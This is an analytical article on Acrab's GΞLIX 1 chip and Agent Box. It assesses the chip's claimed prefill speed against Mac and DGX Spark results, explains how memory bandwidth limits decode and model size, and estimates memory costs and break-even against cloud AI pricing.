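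GΞLIX 1 may also spend time waiting for data. Acrab has not disclosed how many tokens the chip handles at a time. If it handles only 128, perhaps because its caches are small, it would have to read almost the whole model 79 times to process the prompt, since even 128 tokens are likely to use nearly every expert. With 8-bit parameters, the reading alone would take about 7 seconds, as long as the entire test.

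The count of useful operations also leaves out attention, but even if attention doubled the work, GΞLIX 1 would have used only about 3 per cent of 700 TOPS.

Software is probably another cause. Engineers have to write and tune separate code for each kind of operation on a new chip, which often takes years. If software is the main problem, GΞLIX 1 could get much faster without changing the hardware. If the main problem is the caches or the NPU's design, Acrab would have to fix it in its next chip.

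The figure of 1,416.8 may still be correct, but 700 TOPS is a poor guide to how long a user will wait. The AX8860P's headline rating is only about a third as high, yet in Sipeed's tests it did more than three times as much useful arithmetic per second on a similar kind of model.

### Does the Mac figure hold up?

Owners of M4 Pro machines have measured much faster prefill than Acrab did. The website of oMLX, a program for running models on Macs, collects speed tests from users. In oMLX's *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it*, an M4 Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory read 726.7 tokens a second on an 8K prompt (8,192 tokens) and 693.5 on a 16K prompt. In another oMLX test, a machine with 48 gigabytes reached 709.3 and 684.5. The slowest 8K result on the site with the same 20-core GPU was 621.7. A cheaper M4 Pro with a 16-core GPU reached 610.2 in oMLX's *gemma-4-26b-a4b-it*.

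At these speeds, an M4 Pro would read Acrab's 10,000-token prompt in roughly 14 to 16 seconds instead of 53. GΞLIX 1 would then be 2 to 2.3 times as fast as the M4 Pro, rather than 7.5 times.

This assumes the KV cache was empty when the test began. Acrab's phrase "40K KV cache" could mean that the software reserved space for 40,000 tokens and the prompt filled a quarter of it. Sohail seems to have read it this way, since he described the test as using a 40,000-token context window. The phrase could also mean that the cache already held 40,000 tokens from an earlier conversation and the machines then read 10,000 more. That would be much harder, because the machines would have to compare each new token with at least 40,000 others.

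The oMLX results give an estimate of the Mac's speed in the harder case. The 64-gigabyte machine took 53.6 seconds to read a 32K prompt and 128.6 seconds to read a 64K prompt, so it read the extra 32,768 tokens in 75 seconds, or about 437 tokens a second. The same calculation for the 48-gigabyte machine gives about 331 tokens a second. Acrab's 10,000 tokens would fall near the middle of the range from 32K to 64K, so a full cache would explain only part of the Mac's slowness. GΞLIX 1 would be 3.2 to 4.3 times as fast as the Mac.

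Of the other things that could have slowed the Mac down, the software is the most likely. Acrab's release does not name the program that ran on either machine, and the choice can make a large difference. In another NVIDIA forum thread, *Gemma 4 Models* (2026), users ran the same Gemma model on DGX Sparks with a 2,048-token prompt. They got about 1,930 tokens a second with Ollama, a popular program that is easy to set up, and about 5,900 with vLLM, which is designed for speed. In *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark*, a tester who spent a week comparing programs concluded that using the same test procedure for each one "turned out to matter more than anything else I did".

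Quantization, storing parameters in fewer bits, is a less likely cause on its own. The two faster oMLX machines used about 27 and 15 gigabytes of memory at 8K, which suggests 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the model, yet their prefill speeds were within 3 per cent of each other. Quantization could still have slowed the Mac indirectly. Acrab did not give the Mac's memory size, but the basic M4 Pro Mac Mini has 24 gigabytes, too little to hold the 8-bit version, so it would have to keep fetching parameters from its much slower storage drive.

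Using fewer bits could speed up prefill considerably on the GΞLIX 1, because NPUs usually calculate faster with numbers stored in fewer bits. If Acrab ran a 4-bit model on its own chip and an 8-bit one on the Mac, the comparison was unfair. But there is no evidence that it did this, and Acrab may have run the Mac with a common program at its default settings. Until Acrab publishes the details, a lead of 2 to 4 times is a more reasonable expectation than 7.5 times.

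### Newer Apple chips and the DGX Spark

The M4 Pro was no longer Apple's latest chip of its class when Acrab launched GΞLIX 1. On an M5 Pro laptop, jalemieux measured 1,545 tokens a second with a 2,048-token prompt and an 8-bit version of the model. This is slightly faster than GΞLIX 1, but the prompt was a fifth as long, and a longer one would probably have lowered the speed a little.

The M5 Max, a larger and more expensive chip, is much faster. It read 3,677 tokens a second at 8K and 3,616 at 16K in oMLX's *gemma-4-26b-a4b-it-UD* test, and a second oMLX test gave almost the same results.

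The next table compares the machines under both interpretations of Acrab's test. The last column estimates how fast each machine reads new text when the cache is already long. The estimates for the Macs use the same subtraction as before.

| Machine | Prefill with an empty cache (tokens/s) | Prefill with a long cache (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| GΞLIX 1, Acrab's test | 1,417, if the cache was empty | 1,417, if the cache was full |
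| M4 Pro, Acrab's test | 189, if the cache was empty | 189, if the cache was full |
| M4 Pro, oMLX users | 610–727 | about 330–440 |
| M5 Max, oMLX users | 3,616–3,677 | about 2,150 |
| DGX Spark, forum users | 5,053 | about 950–1,300 |

The DGX Spark reads new text much more slowly when its cache is already long. *Gemma 4 Day-1 Inference on NVIDIA DGX Spark* reports 5,053 tokens a second on an 8K prompt, but 1,294 for new text when the cache already held 32K tokens. The lower end of the range comes from waiting times in *Gemma 4 Models*, where a DGX Spark took about 14.5 seconds to start answering at 32K and about 49 seconds at 65K.

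How good Acrab's result is therefore depends on what "40K KV cache" means. If the cache was empty, the DGX Spark is 3.6 times as fast as GΞLIX 1. If it was full, GΞLIX 1 is 10 to 50 per cent faster, which would be impressive for a start-up's first chip. However, the DGX Spark figures date from the first two days after Gemma 4's release in April 2026, and the user who started the thread expected them to improve as the software matured.

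The evidence is mixed on whether the cache was full during the test. Acrab wrote that it designed the chip to respond quickly with long prompts and large context windows, so testing with a full cache would make sense. A full cache would also bring the Mac's slow result closer to what owners have measured. But a company that got this result with a full cache would normally say so, because the number looks ordinary otherwise.

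## How memory limits the speed and size of the models it can run

The speed at which a chip reads memory usually limits how fast a model writes its answer, a stage called decode. GΞLIX 1 reads memory at up to 273 gigabytes a second, the same rate as the Mac Mini it beat in Acrab's prefill test. Memory capacity also limits which models the machine can run, because a model that doesn't fit is usually too slow to be useful.

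### How a model writes an answer

Each new token passes through the same layers as the prompt did:

1. In each layer, the chip reads the parameters from memory, or only those of the chosen experts in a mixture-of-experts model.
2. It also reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the KV cache and adds the new token's own.
3. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one.

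The chip normally can't start on the next token until it has picked the current one, so each reading of the parameters produces only one token. In prefill, one reading serves hundreds or thousands. The chip's caches don't help much, because they are far smaller than the model. By the time the chip needs a parameter again, it has read gigabytes of others and overwritten the cached copy, so the L2 cache's bandwidth of 768 gigabytes a second doesn't raise the limit.

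For a single user, the limit is:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The number of bytes read per token is roughly the number of active parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each reads 50 gigabytes per token. GΞLIX 1 could generate at most 5.5 tokens a second with that model. A mixture-of-experts model with 5 billion active parameters, also at 4 bits, reads only 2.5 gigabytes per token, which raises the maximum to 109 tokens a second.

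| Active parameters | Maximum at 16 bits (tokens/s) | Maximum at 8 bits (tokens/s) | Maximum at 4 bits (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion (dense) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 12 billion | 11 | 23 | 46 |
| 5 billion | 27 | 55 | 109 |
| 3.8 billion (Gemma 4 26B A4B) | 36 | 72 | 144 |

The NPU uses less than 0.2 per cent of its 700 TOPS at these speeds, because writing 109 tokens a second with 5 billion active parameters takes only about 1.1 trillion operations a second. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* says that extra computing power helps AI chips in general with prefill but not decode. If Acrab doubled the TOPS of its next chip but kept the same memory, the chip would not write answers any faster for a single user.

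The figure of 273 gigabytes a second follows from the type of memory. Open Source For You reported that GΞLIX 1 uses 256-bit LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in phones and laptops. A 256-bit connection carries 32 bytes per transfer, so at 8.533 billion transfers a second, a standard speed for LPDDR5X, it carries 273 gigabytes a second. No chip sustains this theoretical peak in practice.

Chip makers can raise the limit with faster memory, but it usually holds less or costs much more. Tom's Hardware described a data-centre rack from NVIDIA that keeps the whole model in memory on the chips themselves. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured it at 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a dense model that GΞLIX 1 could run at no more than 9 tokens a second at 8 bits. But each of the rack's 256 chips holds only about 500 megabytes, so it takes about 62 of them to store that model.

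### Measured speeds on machines with the same bandwidth

Acrab has not published a decode speed for GΞLIX 1 in its press releases. The only speed in its July release is for prefill, and press coverage of the launch did not include a decode speed either. The best available guide is therefore the decode speed of other machines with the same memory bandwidth.

The closest match is the DGX Spark, which has 128 gigabytes of LPDDR5X memory with a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second, according to LMSYS's *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* (2025). LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, a program for running models, tested several dense models on it. Ollama, in *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance*, and NVIDIA published results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. vLLM (2026) tested NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active.

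The table compares these results with the formula's maximum, calculated at exactly 4 or 8 bits per parameter. Real model files are usually a little larger.

| Model on one DGX Spark | Bits | Read per token | Maximum (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of maximum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, dense | 8 | 70 GB | 3.9 | 2.7 | 69% | LMSYS |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dense | 8 | 8 GB | 34 | 20.5 | 60% | LMSYS |
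| Llama 3.1 8B, dense | 4 | 4 GB | 68 | 38.7 | 57% | NVIDIA |
| Gemma 3 12B, dense | 4 | 6 GB | 46 | 24.3 | 53% | Ollama |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 12B active | 4 | 6 GB | 46 | 22.7–23.7 | 50–52% | vLLM |
| gpt-oss-120b, 5.1B active | 4 | 2.6 GB | 107 | 41.1 | 38% | Ollama |
| gpt-oss-120b, 5.1B active | 4 | 2.6 GB | 107 | 55.4 | 52% | NVIDIA |

The DGX Spark reached between 38 and 69 per cent of the maximum. Part of the shortfall comes from the memory, which pauses to refresh its contents and to switch between rows of data. The CPU and the display also use this memory. The chip has to read the KV cache as well as the model's parameters, and some parameters in a "4-bit" model take up 8 or 16 bits. Every token also involves small jobs that take time without moving much data, such as choosing experts and picking the next token. These jobs take a larger share of the time when the rest of the work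 is quick, which helps explain why the slowest model in the table came closest to its maximum.

Software accounts for much of the difference between tests of the same model. With gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of OpenAI's model, LMSYS got 49.7 tokens a second from Ollama in October 2025. A month later, LMSYS's *Optimizing GPT-OSS on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (2025) gave an expected speed of about 70 with SGLang, and NVIDIA reported 82.7 with another program, llama.cpp. The memory was equally fast in all three cases. Acrab's software is new, so GΞLIX 1 may start near the bottom of this range and improve later.

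The DGX Spark and the M4 Pro show how little computing power affects the speed of writing tokens. Sohail gives the M4 Pro's bandwidth as 273 gigabytes a second, the same as the DGX Spark's. Gemma results from the machines' owners suggest that the DGX Spark reads prompts about seven times as fast. Yet Raschka, in *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*, found that both wrote about 45 tokens a second with gpt-oss-20b in Ollama.

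GΞLIX 1 will therefore probably generate text at about the same speed as the Mac Mini, however much faster it processes prompts. If both run the 8-bit version of Gemma 4 26B A4B at half the maximum speed, or 36 tokens a second, each would take 28 seconds to generate a 1,000-token answer. With a 10,000-token prompt, GΞLIX 1 would finish after 35 seconds. The Mac would finish after 81 seconds if Acrab's prefill figure for it is right, or after about 43 if it processes prompts as fast as owners have measured. The 7.5-fold lead in prefill would shrink to 2.3-fold or 1.2-fold for the whole task. GΞLIX 1 would keep more of its lead on tasks with a long prompt and a short answer, such as finding one date in a contract.

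Udinmwen reported that Acrab claims performance close to the DGX Spark's. This is plausible for decode, because the two have the same memory bandwidth, but Udinmwen does not say which model or which kind of speed Acrab compared.

### Getting more than one token from each reading

Speculative decoding gets around the limit for a single user. A small "draft" model quickly guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses at once, as if they were a very short prompt. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. In the standard version, this doesn't change the quality of the answer, because the large model checks or generates every token in it.

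If the draft model guesses *k* tokens and the large model accepts each with probability *a*, one reading of the large model produces on average:

tokens per reading = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If the draft model proposes four tokens and each has a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, each pass of the large model yields an average of about 2.8 tokens. If the draft model is a twentieth of the large one's size, running it four times adds about 20 per cent to the data read, so text generation becomes about 2.3 times as fast. LMSYS measured speed-ups of up to twofold on the DGX Spark with models such as Llama 3.1 8B. The gain depends on the text, since a draft model predicts routine code much better than an unusual argument.

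Mixture-of-experts models gain less from speculative decoding. The large model may need different experts for each token it checks, so the chip has to read more parameters than it would for one token. vLLM's test of Nemotron 3 Super had speculative decoding switched off, although the model supports it, so a DGX Spark may be able to run the model faster than 23 tokens a second.

Batching means processing several requests together, so that each reading of the parameters produces one token for every request. LMSYS found that a DGX Spark running Llama 3.1 8B produced 20.5 tokens a second with one request and 368 with 32 requests, 18 times as many, although each request slowed to 11.5 tokens a second.

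Data centres rely on batching because they always have many users waiting. A household or small office seldom does, though an agent could create its own batch by splitting a job into parts and working on them simultaneously. The benefit of batching runs out sooner with a large mixture-of-experts model, because different requests need different experts. vLLM's recommended limit for Nemotron 3 Super on a DGX Spark is four requests at once.

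### How much memory a model needs

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model runs, and memory capacity limits how large a model the chip can run. A mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of capacity but little bandwidth for its size. The chip reads only a few experts for each token, but it has to keep all of them in memory because the next token may need any of them. According to ServeTheHome, Intel compared Llama 2 70B with Kimi K2, a newer model with a trillion parameters, at the Hot Chips conference in 2026. Kimi K2's parameters take up about seven times as much memory, but running it requires reading about a quarter as much data per token. Mixture-of-experts models suit machines like Agent Box, whose type of memory offers a lot of capacity for its bandwidth.

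A model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, 100 gigabytes at 8 bits and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. Developers usually train models at 16 bits, so running one of this size on a desktop device nearly always requires quantization.

In a simple form of quantization, software divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group a scale. It then stores each parameter as a small whole number to be multiplied by its group's scale. Four bits allow 16 whole numbers, for example from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 is stored as 2, which the chip later converts back to 0.2. The rounding errors are usually harmless at 8 bits, but at 4 bits they can make a model noticeably worse, depending on the model and the method.

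The scales also take up space, and developers often leave the most sensitive parameters at higher precision. The 4-bit version of gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and takes up 65 gigabytes, according to *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025), a comparison on a personal blog. That is about 4.4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would take up about 56 gigabytes.

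The blog also tested an RTX 4080, a graphics card with fast memory but only 16 gigabytes of it. It generated 12.5 tokens a second with gpt-oss-120b, against 41 for the DGX Spark, because the model did not fit on the card and the computer had to run 78 per cent of it on its ordinary processor. On a machine with unified memory, whatever does not fit has to stay on the storage drive, which is far slower. If 10 gigabytes of a dense model stayed on a drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second, every token would take at least two seconds.

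### The KV cache and the rest of the system

The KV cache grows with the length of the conversation. For a standard model, its size is:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Each layer keeps several sets of keys and values for a token, and each set is called a key-value head.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes to the key-value cache, or about a third of a megabyte. A 40,000-token conversation takes 13 gigabytes. One of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes 43 gigabytes, almost as much as a 100-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

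Newer models often need a much smaller cache. In gpt-oss-120b, half of the 36 layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, so the cache keeps growing in only the other 18. Each layer has 8 key-value heads of 64 numbers, and the same long conversation takes about 5 gigabytes.

An agent's instructions, tool descriptions, files and earlier messages can easily exceed 20,000 tokens, according to vLLM. It sets a limit of 131,072 tokens for the DGX Spark. Software can halve the size of the cache by storing it at 8 bits, but vLLM advises against this unless memory is short, because it can make the model less predictable and sometimes slower. An agent can also summarise earlier messages and discard the originals, but it may lose a detail it needs later.

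A long cache also slows decode, because the chip has to read it for every token. At 131,072 tokens, the chip reads about 5 gigabytes of cache for gpt-oss-120b on top of 2.6 gigabytes of parameters. This lowers the model's maximum speed on a machine like GΞLIX 1 from 107 tokens a second to about 37. A dense 100-billion-parameter model with a cache like Llama's would fall from 5.5 tokens a second to 2.9. The personal blog mentions a test in which a Mac Studio running gpt-oss-120b slowed from 34 tokens a second to 6 as the conversation grew. Reading the cache probably explains only part of that drop, and software may explain the rest.

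The operating system and other programs also need memory. On the DGX Spark, vLLM uses up to 85 per cent of the 128 gigabytes, leaving 19 for everything else. The next table applies the same percentage to several memory sizes and shows how much would remain for the KV cache after loading a 100-billion-parameter model.

| Installed memory | Available for model and cache | Left for cache at 4 bits | Left for cache at 8 bits |
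|---|---|---|---|
| 48 GB | 41 GB | Model does not fit | Model does not fit |
| 64 GB | 54 GB | 4 GB | Model does not fit |
| 96 GB | 82 GB | 32 GB | Model does not fit |
| 128 GB | 109 GB | 59 GB | 9 GB |

A 16-bit version, at 200 gigabytes, would not fit in any of these machines. Even the 4-bit version is a tight fit in 64 gigabytes, and the 65-gigabyte file of gpt-oss-120b would not fit. A machine with 96 gigabytes could hold that model and a long conversation. Agent Box is also supposed to run vision models, which would take up some of the remaining memory.

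Acrab has not stated Agent Box's memory size in its releases. Open Source For You named the type of memory but not its capacity, and GenK's *Startup Singapore tung hộp AI nhỏ như Mac mini* (2026) listed the memory configuration among the details that still needed independent verification. Sohail wrote that a 100-billion-parameter model would require 128 gigabytes and guessed that this might be the largest version of GΞLIX 1. The DGX Spark fits that much LPDDR5X in a small box. But memory is expensive, so Acrab could instead choose 64 or 96 gigabytes and rely on 4-bit models.

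Sohail reported in July that buyers could get the M4 Pro Mac Mini with at most 48 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 100-billion-parameter model even at 4 bits. If Agent Box has 96 gigabytes or more, its main advantage over that Mac will be that it can run much larger models, which matters more than saving a few seconds in prefill.

### What "100 billion parameter class" can mean

Acrab's claim that GΞLIX 1 can support models "in up to the 100 billion parameter class" is believable if the chip has enough memory. The DGX Spark, which has the same bandwidth, already runs gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, and nothing known about GΞLIX 1 rules out similar results.

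The speed would depend heavily on the model. If GΞLIX 1 does as well as the DGX Spark, it would generate about 40 to 55 tokens a second with 5 billion active parameters and about 23 with 12 billion, both faster than most people read. With a dense model of 100 billion parameters, it would generate only 3 or 4, roughly as fast as a person reads. That might be fast enough for a short answer in a chat, but agents often write long plans and pages of code that nobody reads as they appear. Writing 20,000 tokens would take an agent about 6 to 8 minutes with 5 billion active parameters, 14 minutes with 12 billion, and an hour and a half or more with the dense model.

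The maximum model size a machine supports doesn't show how long users will wait for output. NVIDIA's *MSI EdgeXpert*, a product page for a 128-gigabyte machine with the same chip as the DGX Spark, advertises models of up to 200 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that size takes up 100 gigabytes, so it just fits. If it were dense, though, it could generate no more than 2.7 tokens a second. For Qwen3 235B, a slightly larger model, NVIDIA linked two DGX Sparks and got 11.7 tokens a second.

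Acrab's claim also applies to the chip, but the amount of memory depends on the product the chip is built into. Another manufacturer could put GΞLIX 1 into a storage box or a robot with 32 gigabytes, which could not hold a 100-billion-parameter model even at 4 bits. For Agent Box, a buyer would need to know the memory size and the decode speed on a named model of this size, preferably with a long conversation already in the cache. Acrab's only published speed test used a model with 25 billion parameters, a quarter as many.

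## What Agent Box would cost, and when it is cheaper than cloud AI

Acrab has not published a price for Agent Box, but a press report in August implied that it would be about $1,000. That would barely cover the memory, because a machine needs at least 64 gigabytes to hold a 100-billion-parameter model, and memory became very expensive in 2026. Even at $1,000, most people would spend less by renting the same model in the cloud.

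### The claim of one-fifth the cost

According to Udinmwen's article of 2 August, Acrab claims that Agent Box nearly matches the DGX Spark at about a fifth of the cost and on half the power. The article prices the DGX Spark at $5,000, which would put Agent Box at about $1,000. NVIDIA's online store listed the DGX Spark at $4,699 at the time, which would put Agent Box at about $940.

By "costs", Acrab may not have meant the retail price. It could have meant the cost of making the machine, of the chip without its memory, or of owning the machine for several years. Neither Acrab's launch release nor the release that LiveNews.co.nz carried in November gives a price, and the launch release doesn't compare the machine with the DGX Spark. By 5 December there was still no sale date for Agent Box and no report of a customer receiving one.

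The power claim is easier to believe. Mujtaba's *H3C Launches MegaCube, A Compact NVIDIA GB10 Superchip Powered Mini PC* gives a maximum of around 100 watts for a machine with the same chip as the DGX Spark. Half of that, 50 watts, is reasonable for a small desktop computer. Running seven hours a day at 50 watts instead of 100 would save about 130 kilowatt-hours a year, or only $26 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Lower power matters more for heat and fan noise.

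### What the memory alone costs

Data centres are buying so much memory that other customers have to compete for what is left. In an interview for 9to5Google's *Google confirms Pixel 11 price increase* (2026), Shakil Barkat, Google's vice president of devices and services, cited Morgan Stanley data that put a gigabyte of RAM at $2.80 in 2025 and $12 in 2026. The table applies those prices to the memory sizes Acrab might choose.

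| Memory | Cost at $2.80 per GB (2025) | Cost at $12 per GB (2026) | 2026 cost as a share of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB | $90 | $384 | 38% |
| 64 GB | $179 | $768 | 77% |
| 96 GB | $269 | $1,152 | 115% |
| 128 GB | $358 | $1,536 | 154% |

A $1,000 Agent Box with 128 gigabytes of memory would sell for less than the memory alone costs. A 64-gigabyte version would leave Acrab $232 to cover the chip, storage drive, circuit board, power supply, case, assembly, shipping, and any profit for itself or a shop. Only the 32-gigabyte version seems to leave comfortably enough for these, but it could not hold a 100-billion-parameter model.

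The estimate may be too low. Barkat and The Next Web's *Google confirms higher Pixel 11 prices as RAM costs surge sixfold* both called the increase sixfold, but $12 is only 4.3 times $2.80. If the price did rise sixfold from $2.80, a gigabyte costs $16.80 and 64 gigabytes cost $1,075. The figures are also for phone memory, which Google buys in far larger quantities than Acrab could, and a start-up would normally pay more.

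Memory prices have kept rising since the summer. The price of LPDDR5X, which GΞLIX 1 uses, rose by 78 to 83 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm TrendForce (Digital Trends' *China’s latest LPDDR6 memory breakthrough could be good news for phone buyers*). For the fourth quarter, TrendForce expected contract prices to rise another 10 to 15 per cent for conventional DRAM, the general category of working memory, and 15 to 20 per cent for the flash memory in storage drives (Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026)). It expected the price of phone-type memory to rise more slowly than in the third quarter because it had already jumped (聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*). Supply remains tight even though phone makers are building fewer phones, because memory manufacturers are moving production to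 servers.

Waiting for DRAM prices to fall is unlikely to help Acrab much. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, which add up to a further rise of between 8 and 31 per cent over the year. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Neither forecast shows prices returning to their 2025 level.

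A $1,000 machine would have been much more plausible in 2025, when 128 gigabytes of memory cost about $358. Acrab may have set its target then. It may also have bought memory before the price rose, although that would help only until the stock ran out. Or it could sell Agent Box at a loss to attract developers and device makers. If a 128-gigabyte box cost $1,900 to make and sold for $1,000, Acrab would lose $9 million on the first 10,000, which it could afford. But the manufacturers it wants as customers could not copy a reference design that loses $900 a unit.

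### What rival machines cost

Prices in this market have changed quickly. NVIDIA began selling the DGX Spark for $3,999 in October 2025 and raised the price to $4,699 in February 2026, blaming the memory shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*. The price reached $6,995 in October 2026, according to Funk (2026) in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*. NVIDIA's partners also introduced a version with half the memory for $4,999, more than the full version had cost a month earlier.

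If Acrab's "one-fifth" still held after October, Agent Box would cost $1,400 based on the 128-gigabyte DGX Spark or $1,000 based on the 64-gigabyte one. But the DGX Spark is easy to undercut because it includes a 4-terabyte drive and a fast network card for linking several machines, which most households would never use. Tom's Hardware noted in February that Asus sold a version with a 1-terabyte drive for $3,267, when NVIDIA charged $4,699.

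Computers with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 are a better guide to what Agent Box might cost, because this chip also combines a CPU, a GPU and an NPU with up to 128 gigabytes of unified memory. In October, TechRadar's *Slowly going down?* found a 128-gigabyte model from Moginsok, a little-known Chinese brand, for $3,299. It was the cheapest of its kind, yet cost almost twice what similar machines had sold for just over a year before. GMKtec's 128-gigabyte model cost $2,699 in February, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *NVIDIA DGX Spark ancora più cara*, and $3,650 in October.

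| Machine | Memory | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrab Agent Box | Not disclosed | About $1,000, if "costs" means price | No sale date |
| Tiiny AI Pocket Lab | 80 GB | $1,299–1,399 in March | Crowdfunded, with delivery estimated for August 2026 |
| GMKtec, AMD Ryzen | 64 GB | $2,349 | On sale in October |
| Mac Mini, top configuration for AI | 48 GB at most in July | $3,199 | On sale |
| Moginsok MG01, AMD Ryzen | 128 GB | $3,299 | On sale in October |
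| Ghost Core | 24 GB on the graphics card, 64 GB in the computer | $3,499 | First batch sold out |
| GMKtec, AMD Ryzen | 128 GB | $3,650 | On sale in October |
| DGX Spark class | 64 GB | $4,999 | On sale from 23 October |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | $6,995 | On sale |

The Pocket Lab is the only rival near $1,000. Tiiny AI, the American start-up that makes it, raised over $1 million on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter within five hours of its launch on 11 March (Tiiny AI, 2026). The device plugs into a laptop or PC instead of replacing it, and Tiiny AI says it can run models of up to 120 billion parameters at about 18 to 40 tokens a second. The company calls this type of product an "AgentBox", a name it was using four months before Acrab launched Agent Box. Tiiny AI set its price before LPDDR5X memory rose by about 80 per cent in the spring. At $12 a gigabyte, the device's 80 gigabytes cost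 $960, which leaves $339 to $439 of the price for everything else. The advertised price therefore doesn't show that a company can make money selling such a device at that price.

The Ghost Core uses an NVIDIA graphics card with 24 gigabytes of its own fast memory, so it suits models of around 30 billion parameters better than models of 100 billion. According to TechRadar's *Teen founder reveals 'personal AI computer' for running local agents*, Ghost bought its cards when they were much cheaper, and the next batch will cost more. Acrab's later units would also cost more to make if its price depended on memory it had bought early.

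GMKtec's two prices allow a rough estimate for Agent Box. The 128-gigabyte version costs $1,301 more than the 64-gigabyte one, or about $20 for each extra gigabyte, though part of the difference may be for storage. If the first 64 gigabytes cost buyers the same, the rest of the machine accounts for about $1,050. Acrab designs its own chip, so it might provide everything except memory for half of that. If it does, and memory costs $12 to $20 a gigabyte, Agent Box would cost about $1,300 to $1,800 with 64 gigabytes and $2,100 to $3,100 with 128. That would still be much cheaper than a DGX Spark, but one to three times more expensive than the August report implied.

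### How long a box takes to pay for itself

Acrab says Agent Box replaces cloud AI's recurring token fees with a single purchase. Whether that saves money depends on how many tokens the owner uses:

break-even point in millions of tokens = purchase price ÷ (cloud price per million tokens − electricity cost per million tokens)

The cloud price should be for the same open-weight model the box would run, or one of the same size. Cloud companies charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. A chat may use similar numbers of each, but an agent reads far more tokens than it writes.

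Suppose an agent starts a task with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and files. It then takes 30 steps. In each step the model writes 200 tokens, such as a command to open a file, and gets 1,000 back. A cloud model usually receives the whole conversation again at every step, so the input grows from 20,000 tokens at the first step to 54,800 at the last. In total, the user pays for 1.12 million input tokens and 6,000 output tokens.

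The following example uses illustrative cloud prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, for a mixture-of-experts model with about 100 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active. At these prices the task costs 17 cents, of which a third of a cent is for output and the rest is for input.

Many cloud companies charge less for text that the model has already processed, since they can keep it in a KV cache. In the example, about 95 per cent of the input is repeated text, and if the company charges a tenth of the normal price for it, the task costs less than 3 cents. This discount affects the result more than almost anything else. Applying the full price to all of an agent's tokens makes a local machine look about six times as good as it should.

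A box with GΞLIX 1 could do the same task in a little over four minutes if it reads 1,000 tokens a second, writes 30 and keeps its own cache between steps. The reading speed is Acrab's test result adjusted for a slightly larger model, and the writing speed allows for a long conversation. The table is based on a box that draws 50 watts when working and 10 when idle, with electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The light user gives an agent one such task a day and the heavy user 100, which would keep the box busy for about seven hours. The two purchase prices are the $1,000 implied for Agent Box and the $3,299 price of the cheapest 128-gigabyte Ryzen machine. The table uses the same speed and power draw for both.

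| User | Price of repeated text | Cloud bill per year | Electricity per year | Time to recover $1,000 | Time to recover $3,299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Full price | $63 | $18 | 22 years | 73 years |
| Light | One-tenth | $10 | $18 | Never | Never |
| Heavy | Full price | $6,270 | $38 | 2 months | 6 months |
| Heavy | One-tenth | $1,020 | $38 | 1 year | 3.4 years |

The heavy user without a discount pays the cloud company about $0.152 per million tokens and would pay $0.001 per million for electricity. Dividing $1,000 by the difference gives about 6.6 billion tokens, which this user goes through in 59 days.

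The light user would lose money on the box at either price. With the discount, the electricity to leave it on all day costs more than the cloud would charge for the same work. Even without the discount, cloud prices would have to be nearly six times higher for this user to recover $1,000 in three years. The result for the heavy user depends on details that Acrab has not disclosed, especially the box's price and whether the software keeps the cache between steps. If the box had to reread the whole conversation at each step, a task would take about 22 minutes and the box could finish only 65 a day.

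Both users could do worse than the table suggests if cloud prices fall. If prices halved every year and the heavy user got the discount, that user would save $978 in the first year, $470 in the second and $216 in the third. Total savings would be less than $1,800 by the time electricity for the box cost more than the cloud. A $1,000 box would still pay for itself in a little over a year, but a $3,299 box never would. But the owner could sell the machine later or use it as an ordinary computer, and 128-gigabyte machines have recently gone up in price.

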